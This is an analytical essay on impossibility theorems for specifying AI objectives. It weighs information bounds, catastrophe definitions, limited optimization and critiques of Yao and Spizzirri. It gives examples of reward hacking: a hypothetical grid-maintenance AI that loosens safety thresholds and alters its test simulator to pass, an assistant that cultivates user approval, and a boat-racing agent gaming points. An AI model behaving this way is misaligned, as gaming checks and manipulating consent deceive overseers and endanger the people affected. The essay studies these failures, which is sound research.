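One possible answer is that the proxy must be perfect. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a finite number of states of the world, each worth between 0 and 1, and suppose the designer can limit only the share of states that the proxy gets wrong. They prove that if people regard no state as perfect, one wrong value can lead to disaster. In their example, an AI system controls two railway switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, diverting one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash, worth 0. If the proxy gets the first three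 values right but gives the crash a value of 1, a powerful system will crash the trains.

This shows that at least one nearly correct proxy is disastrous, but not that a designer is likely to end up with it. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and a proxy with one random error would rarely give the worst setting the highest score. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, every method of producing a proxy gives bad results on average unless the proxy carries enough information about the true reward.

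### The model

An agent picks a policy, which leads to an *outcome*, such as a complete record of what happens to an electricity grid over ten years. The environment ρ gives the probability ρ(o | π) that policy π leads to outcome o. The true reward r* gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1, and the proxy r̂ gives it another score. Both scores depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. Marklund and colleagues call such reward functions *consequentialist*.

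The designer chooses the proxy without knowing the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. For example, an electricity company might use an AI system to maintain its software, with a proxy that penalizes outages and rewards passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the system loosens the thresholds. To keep passing the tests, it alters the simulator. The designer could correct either fault after noticing it, but there may be too many possible faults to anticipate.

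The model treats r* as random, although a designer presumably has definite preferences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest that the randomness represents the designer's uncertainty. Before working out how to write their preferences down, designers don't know which of the many possible reward functions matches them. The average is over these possibilities, so it measures how good a method of designing proxies is, and a designer might still get a good proxy by luck.

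The *mutual information* I(r*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the designer sends the agent a message of k bits and the agent builds the proxy from that message alone, the mutual information can't exceed k. A lower bound on the mutual information is therefore a lower bound on the message's length. The message could be computer code, written principles or people's choices between outcomes.

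### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The upper one, the *contemporary value* V₀, is the highest average true reward a policy can achieve if it is chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless.

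The lower reference point, the *primordial value* V̄, is the best average true reward from an agent that knows the environment but maximizes a reward function unrelated to the true one. For example, a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal might make the world unlivable. A catastrophe is an average true reward below some threshold V†, which lies between the two reference points and must be at least V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward obtained by the agent with the unrelated reward function.

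This definition is useful only if a capable agent with an arbitrary goal does far more harm than an incompetent one, which a sceptic might dispute. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues call a definition of this kind "problematic" because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment. They replace the upper reference point with the *baseline value* V∅, the value that results if nobody deploys the agent. They replace the lower one with the *orthogonal value* V⊥, the value of a course of events that is unrelated to the designer's preferences and has the simplest possible description. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, that course of events might be a world that contains only air.

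The new definition also allows for degrees. Performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

If the baseline value is 8 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that achieves 2 has lost three-quarters of the difference, so its performance is 0.75-catastrophic.

The change makes little difference to the theorem about information. That theorem assumes that all outcomes have the same distribution of rewards and that an outcome's reward is unrelated to whether the agent can reach it. The outcome an agent reaches by pursuing an arbitrary goal then has the same average reward as an outcome picked without any goal, so the two lower reference points are equal.

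### The theorem and its proof

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The theorem also uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between two probabilities a and b,

d(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

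which is zero when a and b are equal and grows as they move apart. Marklund and colleagues prove that **if the average true reward is at least V†, then**

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other, drawn from the same distribution, and unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.

A special case shows why the bound holds. Suppose that each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Safe outcomes have a reward of 1, and unsafe outcomes have a reward of 0. The agent can bring about any attainable outcome with certainty, so it picks the one with the highest proxy reward. With an arbitrary goal, it would get a safe outcome 1% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of policies are safe, so that a random policy does much better than an agent with an arbitrary goal,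 and that the threshold is 0.5.

(If each policy leads to a different outcome, 60% of policies can be safe while only 1% of attainable outcomes are safe, but only because there are infinitely many of both. In a finite world, many policies would have to lead to the same safe outcomes, as when most untrained networks leave the robot on the floor.)

We now give every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, then draw one label. Only the outcomes with that label are attainable, so each outcome has the right chance of being attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before the draw. Let vᵢ be the probability that the outcome with the highest proxy reward among those labelled i is safe. The average true reward is the average of vᵢ over all labels, so that average must be at least 0.5.

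If the proxy carried no information about the true reward, each vᵢ would be 0.01. Raising vᵢ above 0.01 takes at least d(vᵢ‖0.01) bits of information about the outcomes labelled i. Guaranteeing a safe outcome, for example, takes log₂ 100 bits (about 6.6), enough to single out one possibility in a hundred. The rewards of outcomes with different labels are independent, so the designer has to supply bits for each label separately. The divergence is convex, so the total is smallest when every vᵢ is 0.5. The proxy therefore needs at least 1,000,000 × d(0.5‖0.01) bits.

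The general proof uses the proxy's ranking of outcomes instead of labels. No outcome has an attainability above p, so the agent often has to settle for one far down the ranking, and roughly the first 1/p outcomes in the ranking have to be good enough on average. Marklund and colleagues compare these outcomes to a contingency plan. The argument doesn't depend on whether someone wrote the proxy by hand or trained it on data, so it also covers methods not yet invented.

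### Whether the amount is prohibitive

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline, V̄ + σ̄/2, of 0.01, the divergence is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

Because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the baseline, even a baseline of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises it to only about 165 bits.

| Highest attainability | Bound with baseline 0.01 | Bound with baseline 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
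| One in a million | 0.3 megabytes | 21 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 290 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 21 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a designer would have to supply a "prohibitively large amount of information". They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

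The theorem doesn't justify multiplying those two numbers. The divergence reflects the information needed to find a safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, a few bits are enough, however long the full description is. For the divergence to reach a terabyte with the threshold at 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. It might be that low if outcomes were arbitrary arrangements of matter, but most of the terabyte would then concern things that all safe outcomes share, such as breathable air. A designer could explain these once, whereas the theorem counts them again for every outcome because it assumes the rewards are independent.

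The amounts in the table are practical to store. A short novel takes up about 0.3 megabytes, and 290 gigabytes fits on a laptop. But the information may still be hard to collect. A choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so a designer relying on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them when attainability is one in a million, which would be a big but feasible project. At one in a trillion, the designer would need nearly 300 choices from every person alive.

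In the special case, the true requirement isn't much higher than the lower bound. The designer could go through the outcomes in order and record which ones are safe, stopping after 700,000 safe ones. This record would serve as a safe objective of about 5.7 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes, with a slightly better than even chance that at least one of the safe outcomes recorded was attainable. Making the record would require inspecting about 70 million outcomes. The bound measures how much information the objective must carry, not the work of obtaining that information, which may well be the greater obstacle.

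### Outcomes that have something in common

The bound is large mainly because p is small, and p depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Suppose every outcome includes the results of 40 coin tosses that the agent can't influence. Then no outcome can have an attainability above about one in a trillion, so with a baseline of 0.01 the theorem requires about 300 gigabytes. This figure depends on the assumption that the designer's reward for one sequence of tosses gives no information about the reward for another. A designer who doesn't care how the coins land doesn't need to supply this much information.

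Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a limitation and prove a second theorem that relaxes it. This theorem assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, with the same true reward for all outcomes in a group and independent rewards across groups. The same bound holds, except that p is the attainability of the most attainable group, where reaching any outcome in a group counts as reaching the group. If we group together outcomes that differ only in the coin tosses, the tosses no longer affect the bound.

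They argue that p would still be tiny after grouping, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Grouping does leave p unchanged if each group is attainable either as a whole or not at all and the environment involves no chance. But p can rise enormously if outcomes in the same group are attainable independently of each other. For example, if each group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, then a given group has a 63% chance of containing an attainable outcome, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4.

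The electricity grid is probably closer to this second case. It is almost impossible to produce any one exact ten-year log of sensor readings, but a competent agent could very probably produce some log in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. The second theorem gives a large bound only if the designer has independent views about very many groups, each hard to reach.

Even the second theorem leaves out most of what an agent could infer. An agent that learns that the designer hates blackouts in one city can reasonably conclude that the designer hates them in another, but the theorem allows no inferences between groups. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

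Both theorems also assume that good outcomes are no easier to attain than bad ones. A designer can try to make this assumption false. For example, if the electricity company gives the system no access to the safety thresholds or the simulator, the system can't bring about many of the worst outcomes, and the proxy needs less information to avoid the rest.

### Rewards for actions

Rewards that depend directly on actions fall outside the theorems. Marklund and colleagues call these *deontological* and give the example of training a system to imitate what people do. A ban on altering the simulator would also be deontological, and would exclude many harmful plans without anyone having to compare their outcomes. But imitation can't teach a system to do what nobody knows how to do, whereas a designer can write a consequentialist reward for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

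The distinction between actions and outcomes is not sharp, because an outcome could include a log of everything the agent did. A ban on certain actions would then be a reward function over outcomes. That function would violate the independence assumption, because it would give many outcomes a low reward for the same reason.

Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods of AI development. This may be true of the objectives, but it doesn't follow that the resulting systems are dangerous. Developers often stop training early and deploy the system without further learning. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is not explicitly maximizing a consequentialist objective, though it may behave as if it were.

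### Limited optimization and later learning

An agent that doesn't maximize the proxy completely can do well with very little information. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that chooses among the best uninformed policies, the ones that achieve the contemporary value V₀. It picks each with a probability proportional to

e^(λ × expected proxy reward).

λ measures *optimization pressure*. When it is zero, all these policies are equally likely, and as it rises, the agent increasingly favours those with a high proxy reward. Suppose there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. Then, however few bits the proxy may carry, some proxy and some positive λ give an average true reward above V₀. This result is called "Goldilocks' Law".

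The proof uses a proxy equal to ηr* plus random noise, where η is a small positive number. As λ first rises from zero, the noise favours good and bad policies equally, so on average only the ηr* term matters. The average true reward therefore rises at a rate of η times the variance in the policies' true values.

The gain may be very small. If two policies are worth 0.7 and 0.5, the variance is 0.01, so with an η of 0.1 the average reward initially rises by only 0.001 for each unit of λ. The theorem also doesn't show how to find a suitable λ. It assumes the proxy's errors average out, but real proxies often have systematic errors. If the count of outages makes loosening the thresholds look good, even slight pressure pushes the system the wrong way.

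Cross and colleagues also favour limiting optimization. They mention *quantilizers*, which pick at random from, say, the best 10% of actions instead of always taking the best one. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for departing from a base policy, and their experiments are better evidence that limiting optimization works than the theorem is.

Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning the designer's preferences while it operates. The designer could comment on its behavior, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or infer preferences from its surroundings. They prove nothing about this remedy, but their special case shows why it might help so much. Once the agent knows which outcomes are attainable, it no longer needs a plan for a million different labels. It could describe the attainable outcomes to the designer one at a time and find a safe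 one after about a hundred questions on average. This assumes that the designer can recognize a safe outcome from a description and that the agent describes outcomes honestly, even when its current proxy would reward it for misleading the designer.

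## Which axioms a theorem about AI objectives would need

Arrow could prove a theorem about every social welfare function because the term has an exact definition. Each published theorem about AI objectives uses its own model, and none starts from a general definition of specifying an objective and a short list of conditions that most designers would accept. The definition, six requirements and worked examples given here are original.

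### The procedure to be ruled out

A *specification procedure* turns the designer's true reward function r into a message, then turns the message into a fixed proxy reward. The system then learns which set E of outcomes it can bring about, and picks the outcome in E with the highest proxy reward. An impossibility theorem would show that no procedure gives acceptable results for every r and every E in its domain.

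The definition requires the designer to write the message before knowing E, because a designer who already knew E could name its best member.

Marklund and colleagues use a similar model, but their theorem concerns the average result. Arrow's conditions must hold for every profile, so one bad profile disqualifies a rule. For AI objectives the average is usually the better choice, because a theorem about one strange case in a billion would not worry most designers.

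### Six requirements

- *Wide domain of values*: the procedure works for every true reward function in some large set.
- *Wide domain of environments*: it works whichever outcomes turn out to be available.
- *Finite specification*: the message has at most a stated number of bits.
- *Strong optimization*: the system always finds the available outcome with the highest proxy reward.
- *Usefulness*: in at least a stated share of the environments where the system could improve on doing nothing, it does so.
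- *Safety*: the true reward stays above a stated threshold.

We can test such a list by dropping each requirement in turn and looking for a procedure that meets the rest. If everyone already knew the designer's values, no message would be necessary. If everyone knew the environment, a few bits would be enough to identify the best available outcome. With no limit on the message, the designer could send the true reward of every outcome. A weak optimizer may do little harm with a bad proxy. If the system did not have to be useful, the designer could reward it for staying switched off, and if it did not have to be safe, almost any proxy would meet the other requirements. Each requirement therefore rules out an easy solution, but whether all six conflict depends on the numbers and domains we choose for them.

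The limit on the message is the easiest axiom to defend. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with contracts. When a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, neither party means the contract to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, but the contract doesn't list these exceptions. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee every case, because drafting takes time and money, and because a court couldn't verify some of the facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart for each of these reasons in reward design. These reasons don't establish how many bits a designer can specify, which a theorem would need.

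The safety threshold has to be fixed in advance. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that otherwise people can describe almost any harm as unintended after it happens. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its work would have matched what people wanted at the time, but if transformers later did great damage, the system would count as misaligned under a standard based on eventual consequences.

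The domain of values is the hardest requirement to set. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies how many proxies a learner must see before it performs well on the rest of the family. Each proxy has its own examples and its own limit on acceptable error. Any guarantee depends on how the proxies the learner has seen relate to those it hasn't. If they are unrelated, seeing more proxies doesn't help with the rest.

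### Ten outcomes

Suppose a designer, Ann, ranks the ten possible outcomes without ties. The environment will offer two of them, and the system will pick the one with the higher proxy reward. Ann must set the proxy reward before anyone knows which two will be offered.

If the system must never pick the worse outcome, Ann has to convey her exact ranking. Any two different rankings disagree about some pair of outcomes. If Ann sent the same message for both rankings, the system would make the same choice from that pair in each case, and one of those choices would be wrong. There are 10! = 3,628,800 rankings, and 21 bits allow only 2,097,152 messages, so Ann needs 22 bits.

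Now suppose everyone knows that Ann's preferences are single-peaked along a known line, as they might be if the outcomes were room temperatures. The worst outcome must be at one end of the line. If we remove it, the next worst must be at one end of what remains, and so on. Nine choices between two ends determine the ranking, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible rankings, and 9 bits are enough to identify Ann's.

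Suppose Ann cares only about avoiding one catastrophic outcome. She needs a different message for each outcome it could be. If two possible catastrophes shared a message, the system could face a choice between exactly those two, and its choice would be wrong in one of the cases. With ten possible catastrophes, she needs ten messages, which take 4 bits.

| What the system must do | What everyone knows in advance | Messages | Bits |
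|---|---|---|---|
| Never pick the worse outcome | Nothing | 3,628,800 | 22 |
| Never pick the worse outcome | Preferences are single-peaked on a known line | 512 | 9 |
| Never pick the worse outcome | Only nine particular pairs can come up | 512 | 9 |
| Never pick from the bottom five when one of the top five is on offer | Nothing | 252 | 8 |
| Avoid the catastrophe | There is exactly one | 10 | 4 |

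In the third row, the pairs are neighbours on a fixed list (the first and second outcomes, the second and third, and so on). Ann can prefer either outcome in each of these nine pairs, whatever she prefers in the others, so she needs one bit per pair. Narrowing the range of environments therefore reduces the number of bits here as much as narrowing the range of values does.

Ann might also tolerate some mistakes. With the 8-bit message that identifies the top five, the system always chooses correctly when one option is in the top five and the other isn't, which covers 25 of the 45 pairs. If all rankings are equally likely, it guesses correctly on an average of half of the other 20. That makes it right on about 78% of all pairs, compared with 50% if Ann sends nothing.

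In all these cases, the system must pick one of the two outcomes. If it may also decline both, Ann can be safe without sending any message, because the system can decline every time. Suppose instead that the system must take an outcome that is better than nothing whenever one is on offer, and must never take one that is worse than nothing. If any combination of the ten outcomes may be better than nothing, Ann then needs 10 bits, one for each outcome.

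With a million outcomes, an exact ranking takes about 2.3 megabytes, a single-peaked one takes 125 kilobytes, and naming one catastrophe takes 20 bits. The environment and the optimizer are the same in all three cases, so the whole difference comes from the domain of values and the standard of safety. None of these amounts is too large to communicate. The 22 bits in the original example are less than three letters of ordinary text, so the example yields an impossibility only if Ann's message must be shorter than 22 bits.

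### A theorem that is too easy

With infinitely many outcomes, no finite message may be long enough. Suppose the outcomes come in numbered pairs, and exactly one outcome in each pair is catastrophic. Any pattern of catastrophes is possible. The environment will offer one of the pairs, and the system must pick one of the two outcomes. Then **no procedure that uses finite messages avoids catastrophe for every pattern and every pair.**

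To prove this, we list all finite messages, shortest first. If every pattern had its own message, we could list the patterns in the order of their messages. But we can construct a pattern that differs from the first one on the list at pair 1, from the second at pair 2, and so on. This pattern is nowhere on the list, so two patterns must share a message. These two patterns differ at some pair. When the environment offers that pair, the system makes the same choice under both patterns, and under one of them the choice is catastrophic.

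This theorem has the same form as Arrow's. It covers every procedure, uses no probabilities, and has a safety condition that is hard to object to. But it should worry few people, because it allows any pattern of catastrophic outcomes. Someone who finds one outcome catastrophic and another acceptable usually has a reason that also applies to many other pairs of outcomes. If a finite text can state the rule behind the pattern, the designer can send that text.

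People's judgments come from finite brains, so some finite description of them presumably exists, though it may be extremely long and nobody knows how to write it down. A theorem that people should take seriously would have to show that every adequate description is too long or too hard to obtain. Whether that is true depends on facts about human values, not on logic alone. Marklund and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that the rewards of different outcomes, or different groups of outcomes, are independent, which plays much the same role as allowing every pattern.

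The easy theorem doesn't need strong optimization either. Half of the available outcomes are catastrophic, so a system that picks carelessly does as badly as one that picks well by a bad proxy. Optimization matters only if harmful outcomes are rare among the outcomes an unskilled system reaches and common among those that score highly on a proxy. A theorem about the danger of powerful systems has to assume or derive this difference.

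### The published theorems compared

Four of the published theorems involve both a proxy and a system that optimizes it. Eckersley's theorem about populations doesn't, so it is not in the table.

| | Skalse and colleagues | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Cross and colleagues | Marklund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Any non-trivial reward function | Utility that rises with every attribute | Any that vary and treat no state as perfect | Random, independent across outcomes or groups |
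| Environments | Any finite one, taken separately | One with scarce resources | One finite set of states | Random and unknown to the designer |
| Specification | No limit | Some attributes missing | A limited share of errors | Measured in bits |
| Optimization | Any change that raises the proxy | Until the proxy nears its maximum | Unlimited | Complete |
| Usefulness | Proxy is not constant | Proxy rises with each attribute it includes | Proxy is right about most states | Ties depend on outcomes, not policies |
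| Safety | No reversal, however small | Utility stays above a given level | System avoids the worst state | Average stays above a threshold |
| Result | Proxy must rank policies correctly | Every such proxy fails if the floors are low enough | Some proxy fails | Proxy needs at least a certain number of bits |

Usefulness appears in all four papers, though none lists it as a requirement. Skalse and colleagues have to exclude constant proxies, because these never rank two policies in the wrong order.

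The theorem of Marklund and colleagues depends on a technical rule for breaking ties. They note that an electricity company whose AI system does nothing keeps the benefits of its present operation, which counts as safe. A constant proxy carries no information and rates every policy equally. If the system then chose the first policy on a fixed list, and that policy was to leave the grid alone, the company would be safe without supplying a single bit of information, and the theorem would be false. In their model, the system instead chooses the first result it can bring about from a fixed list of results. That result has no connection with what the company wants, so the system does no better than one with an arbitrary goal.

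The result of Cross and colleagues depends heavily on the domain of values. A single error can be catastrophic if people regard no state as perfect, but Cross and colleagues also prove a theorem for people who regard some states as perfect. Suppose there are a million states, of which 10,000 are perfect, and people's values take at least three levels. A proxy can rate the worst state above all others only if it misrates that state and all 10,000 perfect ones. That takes 10,001 errors, so limiting errors to 1% of states rules it out. A proxy with fewer errors could still rate the worst state as highly as the perfect ones, and the system might then, but need not, pick it.

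Only the theorem of Marklund and colleagues covers every way of producing a proxy from a limited message, but it also makes the strongest assumption about values. A theorem as convincing as Arrow's would need to cover as much while allowing what people value in one situation to give information about what they value in another.

### Two papers about traps

Yao (2025) and Spizzirri (2026) go further and argue that the whole approach of specifying safe behavior is a trap. Yao's *The Alignment Trap* presents five "pillars of impossibility", and Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* relies on philosophical arguments.

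One of Yao's theorems is that safe policies have measure zero, so a neural network with randomly chosen parameters has probability zero of being safe. The proof assumes that a network's margin of safety changes continuously with its parameters. But if a network's margin is larger than it needs to be, continuity implies that all networks with nearly the same parameters are also safe. Safe networks therefore have positive measure, and the proof fails. For example, suppose a policy multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by a parameter w, and only outputs above 1 are harmful. Every policy with w between 0 and 1 is safe. Yao's own experiment also suggests that safe policies have positive measure, because 186 of 50,000 random policies passed its safety test.

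A related theorem, that training almost never reaches a safe policy, assumes as an axiom that the set of safe policies is extremely thin. Another assumes that exactly one possible function is safe. With m-bit inputs and yes-or-no outputs, the share of safe functions is then 1 in 2^(2ᵐ). If only one input were dangerous, half of all functions would be safe. Rarity also doesn't show that a function is hard to find, since only one function multiplies every pair of numbers correctly and any calculator computes it.

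Yao's result about checking policies has a sounder basis. For any logical formula, Yao constructs a policy that is unsafe exactly when the formula is false. To prove the policy safe, we must prove that the formula is always true, and no known method does this quickly for every formula. Checking is hard because the method must work for every policy, including one built to be hard to check, and because almost no errors are allowed. If errors on 1% of inputs were acceptable, 300 random tests without a failure would give about 95% confidence that a policy met the standard.

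Yao defends this focus on the worst case by arguing that capable systems seek out unusual situations. That is a good reason to consider the worst inputs a policy might face, but it doesn't mean a developer must be able to check the worst policies anyone could build. A developer can choose a design partly because it is easy to check. As Großmann notes, worst-case results of this kind don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. But current neural networks are not designed for easy checking, so the difficulty may still be serious in practice.

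Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. This is false as stated, because one technique is to replace the policy with one that always gives a safe default response. The replacement may be useless, but Yao's theorem has no usefulness requirement that would exclude this technique.

The paper's opening argument has a similar weakness. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules of good behavior. Yao argues that a system can learn those rules only from examples that cover every case, and that producing those examples would require the very list nobody can write. But a system can learn to recognize cats without a photograph of every cat. Whether a system can also learn safe behavior from incomplete examples is an open question, and Yao assumes that it can't.

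Spizzirri starts from three premises. The first is the philosopher David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what people do implies what anyone ought to do. The second is Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. The third, which Spizzirri adds, is that a capable system changes the world in ways its original instructions don't fit.

Hume's point means that records of people's choices can't settle what a system ought to do. The record looks the same whether someone chose A over B from conviction, on a whim or by mistake. A designer can close the logical gap by adding a premise, for example that the system should give people what they would choose if well informed. Spizzirri replies that any such premise is itself a value judgment. It is, but everyone who acts for a reason relies on value judgments, so needing one doesn't show that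 the resulting objective is unsafe.

Berlin's view is influential but contested. It matters more for a perfect objective than for a safe one, because someone who can't say how much free expression is worth compared with users' safety can still reject a policy that is terrible for both.

The third premise gives Spizzirri's conclusion the most support. Suppose a designer tells an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval, before it takes important actions. Users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant has followed its instructions, which did not distinguish free consent from consent it had cultivated. This case involves more than a wide domain of environments, because the system itself helps create the new situation. Großmann adds that AI systems may change people's values. A theorem that treats the true reward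 as fixed would then have to specify whether the designer's present or future values count.

This premise is plausible for systems that act widely and for a long time, but much less so for a program that translates letters. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for such tools. Spizzirri also argues that the usual remedy for each problem makes another worse, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove every fixed specification must fail. The paper cites Yao's theorem about measure zero as independent support. Without that theorem, Spizzirri's case is a reason to doubt ambitious uses of fixed objectives.

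### Where direct specification ends

Suppose Ann sends the message "pick whichever outcome Ann would prefer on reflection". The message says nothing about any of the ten outcomes, so it works equally well for all 3,628,800 rankings. It is short and fixes an objective in advance, yet the system never picks the worse outcome if it can find out what Ann would prefer.

The earlier proof that Ann needs 22 bits doesn't apply to this message, because it assumed that the same message always leads to the same choice from the same pair. Here the choice also depends on what the system learns about Ann later. This suggests formally defining a specification as *direct* if the system's proxy gives no information about the designer's values beyond what the message gives. Marklund and colleagues build this condition into their model by letting the true reward affect the proxy only through the message.

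On this definition, whether a specification is direct depends on where its information comes from, not on how the instruction is worded. A reward function fitted to Ann's past choices and then frozen is direct, but a system that asks Ann before each decision doesn't have a direct specification. A system that must work out what Ann would want from a fixed collection of her writings does, because the writings are part of the message.

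The boundary still depends on how we describe outcomes. If each outcome includes a record of Ann's verdict, then "reward whatever Ann approves" is a fixed score for outcomes, and we can treat it as a direct specification. Like a ban on certain actions, it violates the independence assumption of Marklund and colleagues, so their theorem doesn't cover it. But the system can also score well by changing Ann's mind, as in the example about consent.

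The words "on reflection" are meant to exclude this, but they need a definition too. Ann would have to say how long she reflects, what information she has, and which influences on her don't count. Spizzirri similarly points out that preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values, and makes the same kind of point about philosophical theories that derive morality from a rational procedure. These theories use different procedures, so a designer has to choose one. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose that AI systems follow principles chosen by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but raises the same objection, that someone still has to define a fair process.

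So every indirect specification has a direct part. Indirect specification may still be easier than direct specification, because describing a procedure may take far fewer words than describing its results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that contracts can be short because law and custom supply the missing terms. For example, a contract for peas doesn't have to mention hurricanes if a court would know what the buyer and seller meant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to build AI systems that can use law and custom to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do.

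Spizzirri instead calls a specification closed if neither the objective nor the concepts used to interpret it can change as a result of the system's own operation. A system that always follows the rule "do what Ann says" is closed, even if it asks her every time, but it is not direct in the sense defined above. A theorem about all closed specifications would therefore cover many systems that a theorem about direct ones would leave out, but Spizzirri doesn't prove such a theorem.

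A theorem can also define the class too broadly. If it covered every finite system that chooses among outcomes it didn't foresee, it would cover Ann. It would then imply that Ann can't safely act on her own values. Few people would accept that unless the theorem relied on the system being a far stronger optimizer than Ann.

### Whether anyone needs such a theorem

Many people who favour caution don't rely on an impossibility theorem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system went round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. Economists study how to write incomplete contracts well, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend the same approach to reward functions. Sometimes it is sensible to leave a gap on purpose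 and fill it when more information is available.

Großmann gives several separate arguments for caution. Values conflict and change, tests and monitors miss things, and rare failures add up when many people use a system. Systems that each do what their users want may also cause harm together. Großmann concludes that safety needs continual work and that no single proof about a model could settle it.

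This kind of argument seems sufficient for deciding whether to release a powerful system. We can ask for evidence that a particular bridge will stand without first proving that every bridge design fails. Finding a mistake in an impossibility proof also doesn't make any system safer. Yao's proof doesn't establish that safe policies have measure zero, but correcting it doesn't tell a developer how to find a safe policy.

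A record of failures is less helpful for deciding what to change. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that the best impossibility results work as design rules. Guo sets three conditions: designers must be able to calculate the limit from what they can observe, the result must show how much they lose by crossing that limit, and the result must lead to a rule about what to do instead. Guo treats Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication as the model to follow. It gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably and shows that suitable codes can approach that rate.

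The example with ten outcomes meets Guo's conditions fairly well. Ann can calculate that she needs 22 bits, and she knows that with fewer, the system will choose wrongly from some pair under some ranking. She can then restrict the pairs, aim only to avoid the catastrophe, or let the system ask her. Marklund and colleagues' theorem meets only some of them. It supports remedies such as weaker optimization and learning during use, but nobody knows how to measure the attainability of the outcomes a real system could reach.

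Even Yao ends with three options: limit what systems can do, accept some risk, or find a kind of safety that doesn't depend on checking behavior against a specification. Each relaxes one of the paper's assumptions. Economists responded to the voting theorems in a similar way, by turning to single-peaked preferences and payments. For AI, limiting what a system has access to is often the easiest change, because a developer can do it without settling any question about human values. But it also limits what the system can achieve, so it suits a translation program better than a system meant to run an electricity grid.
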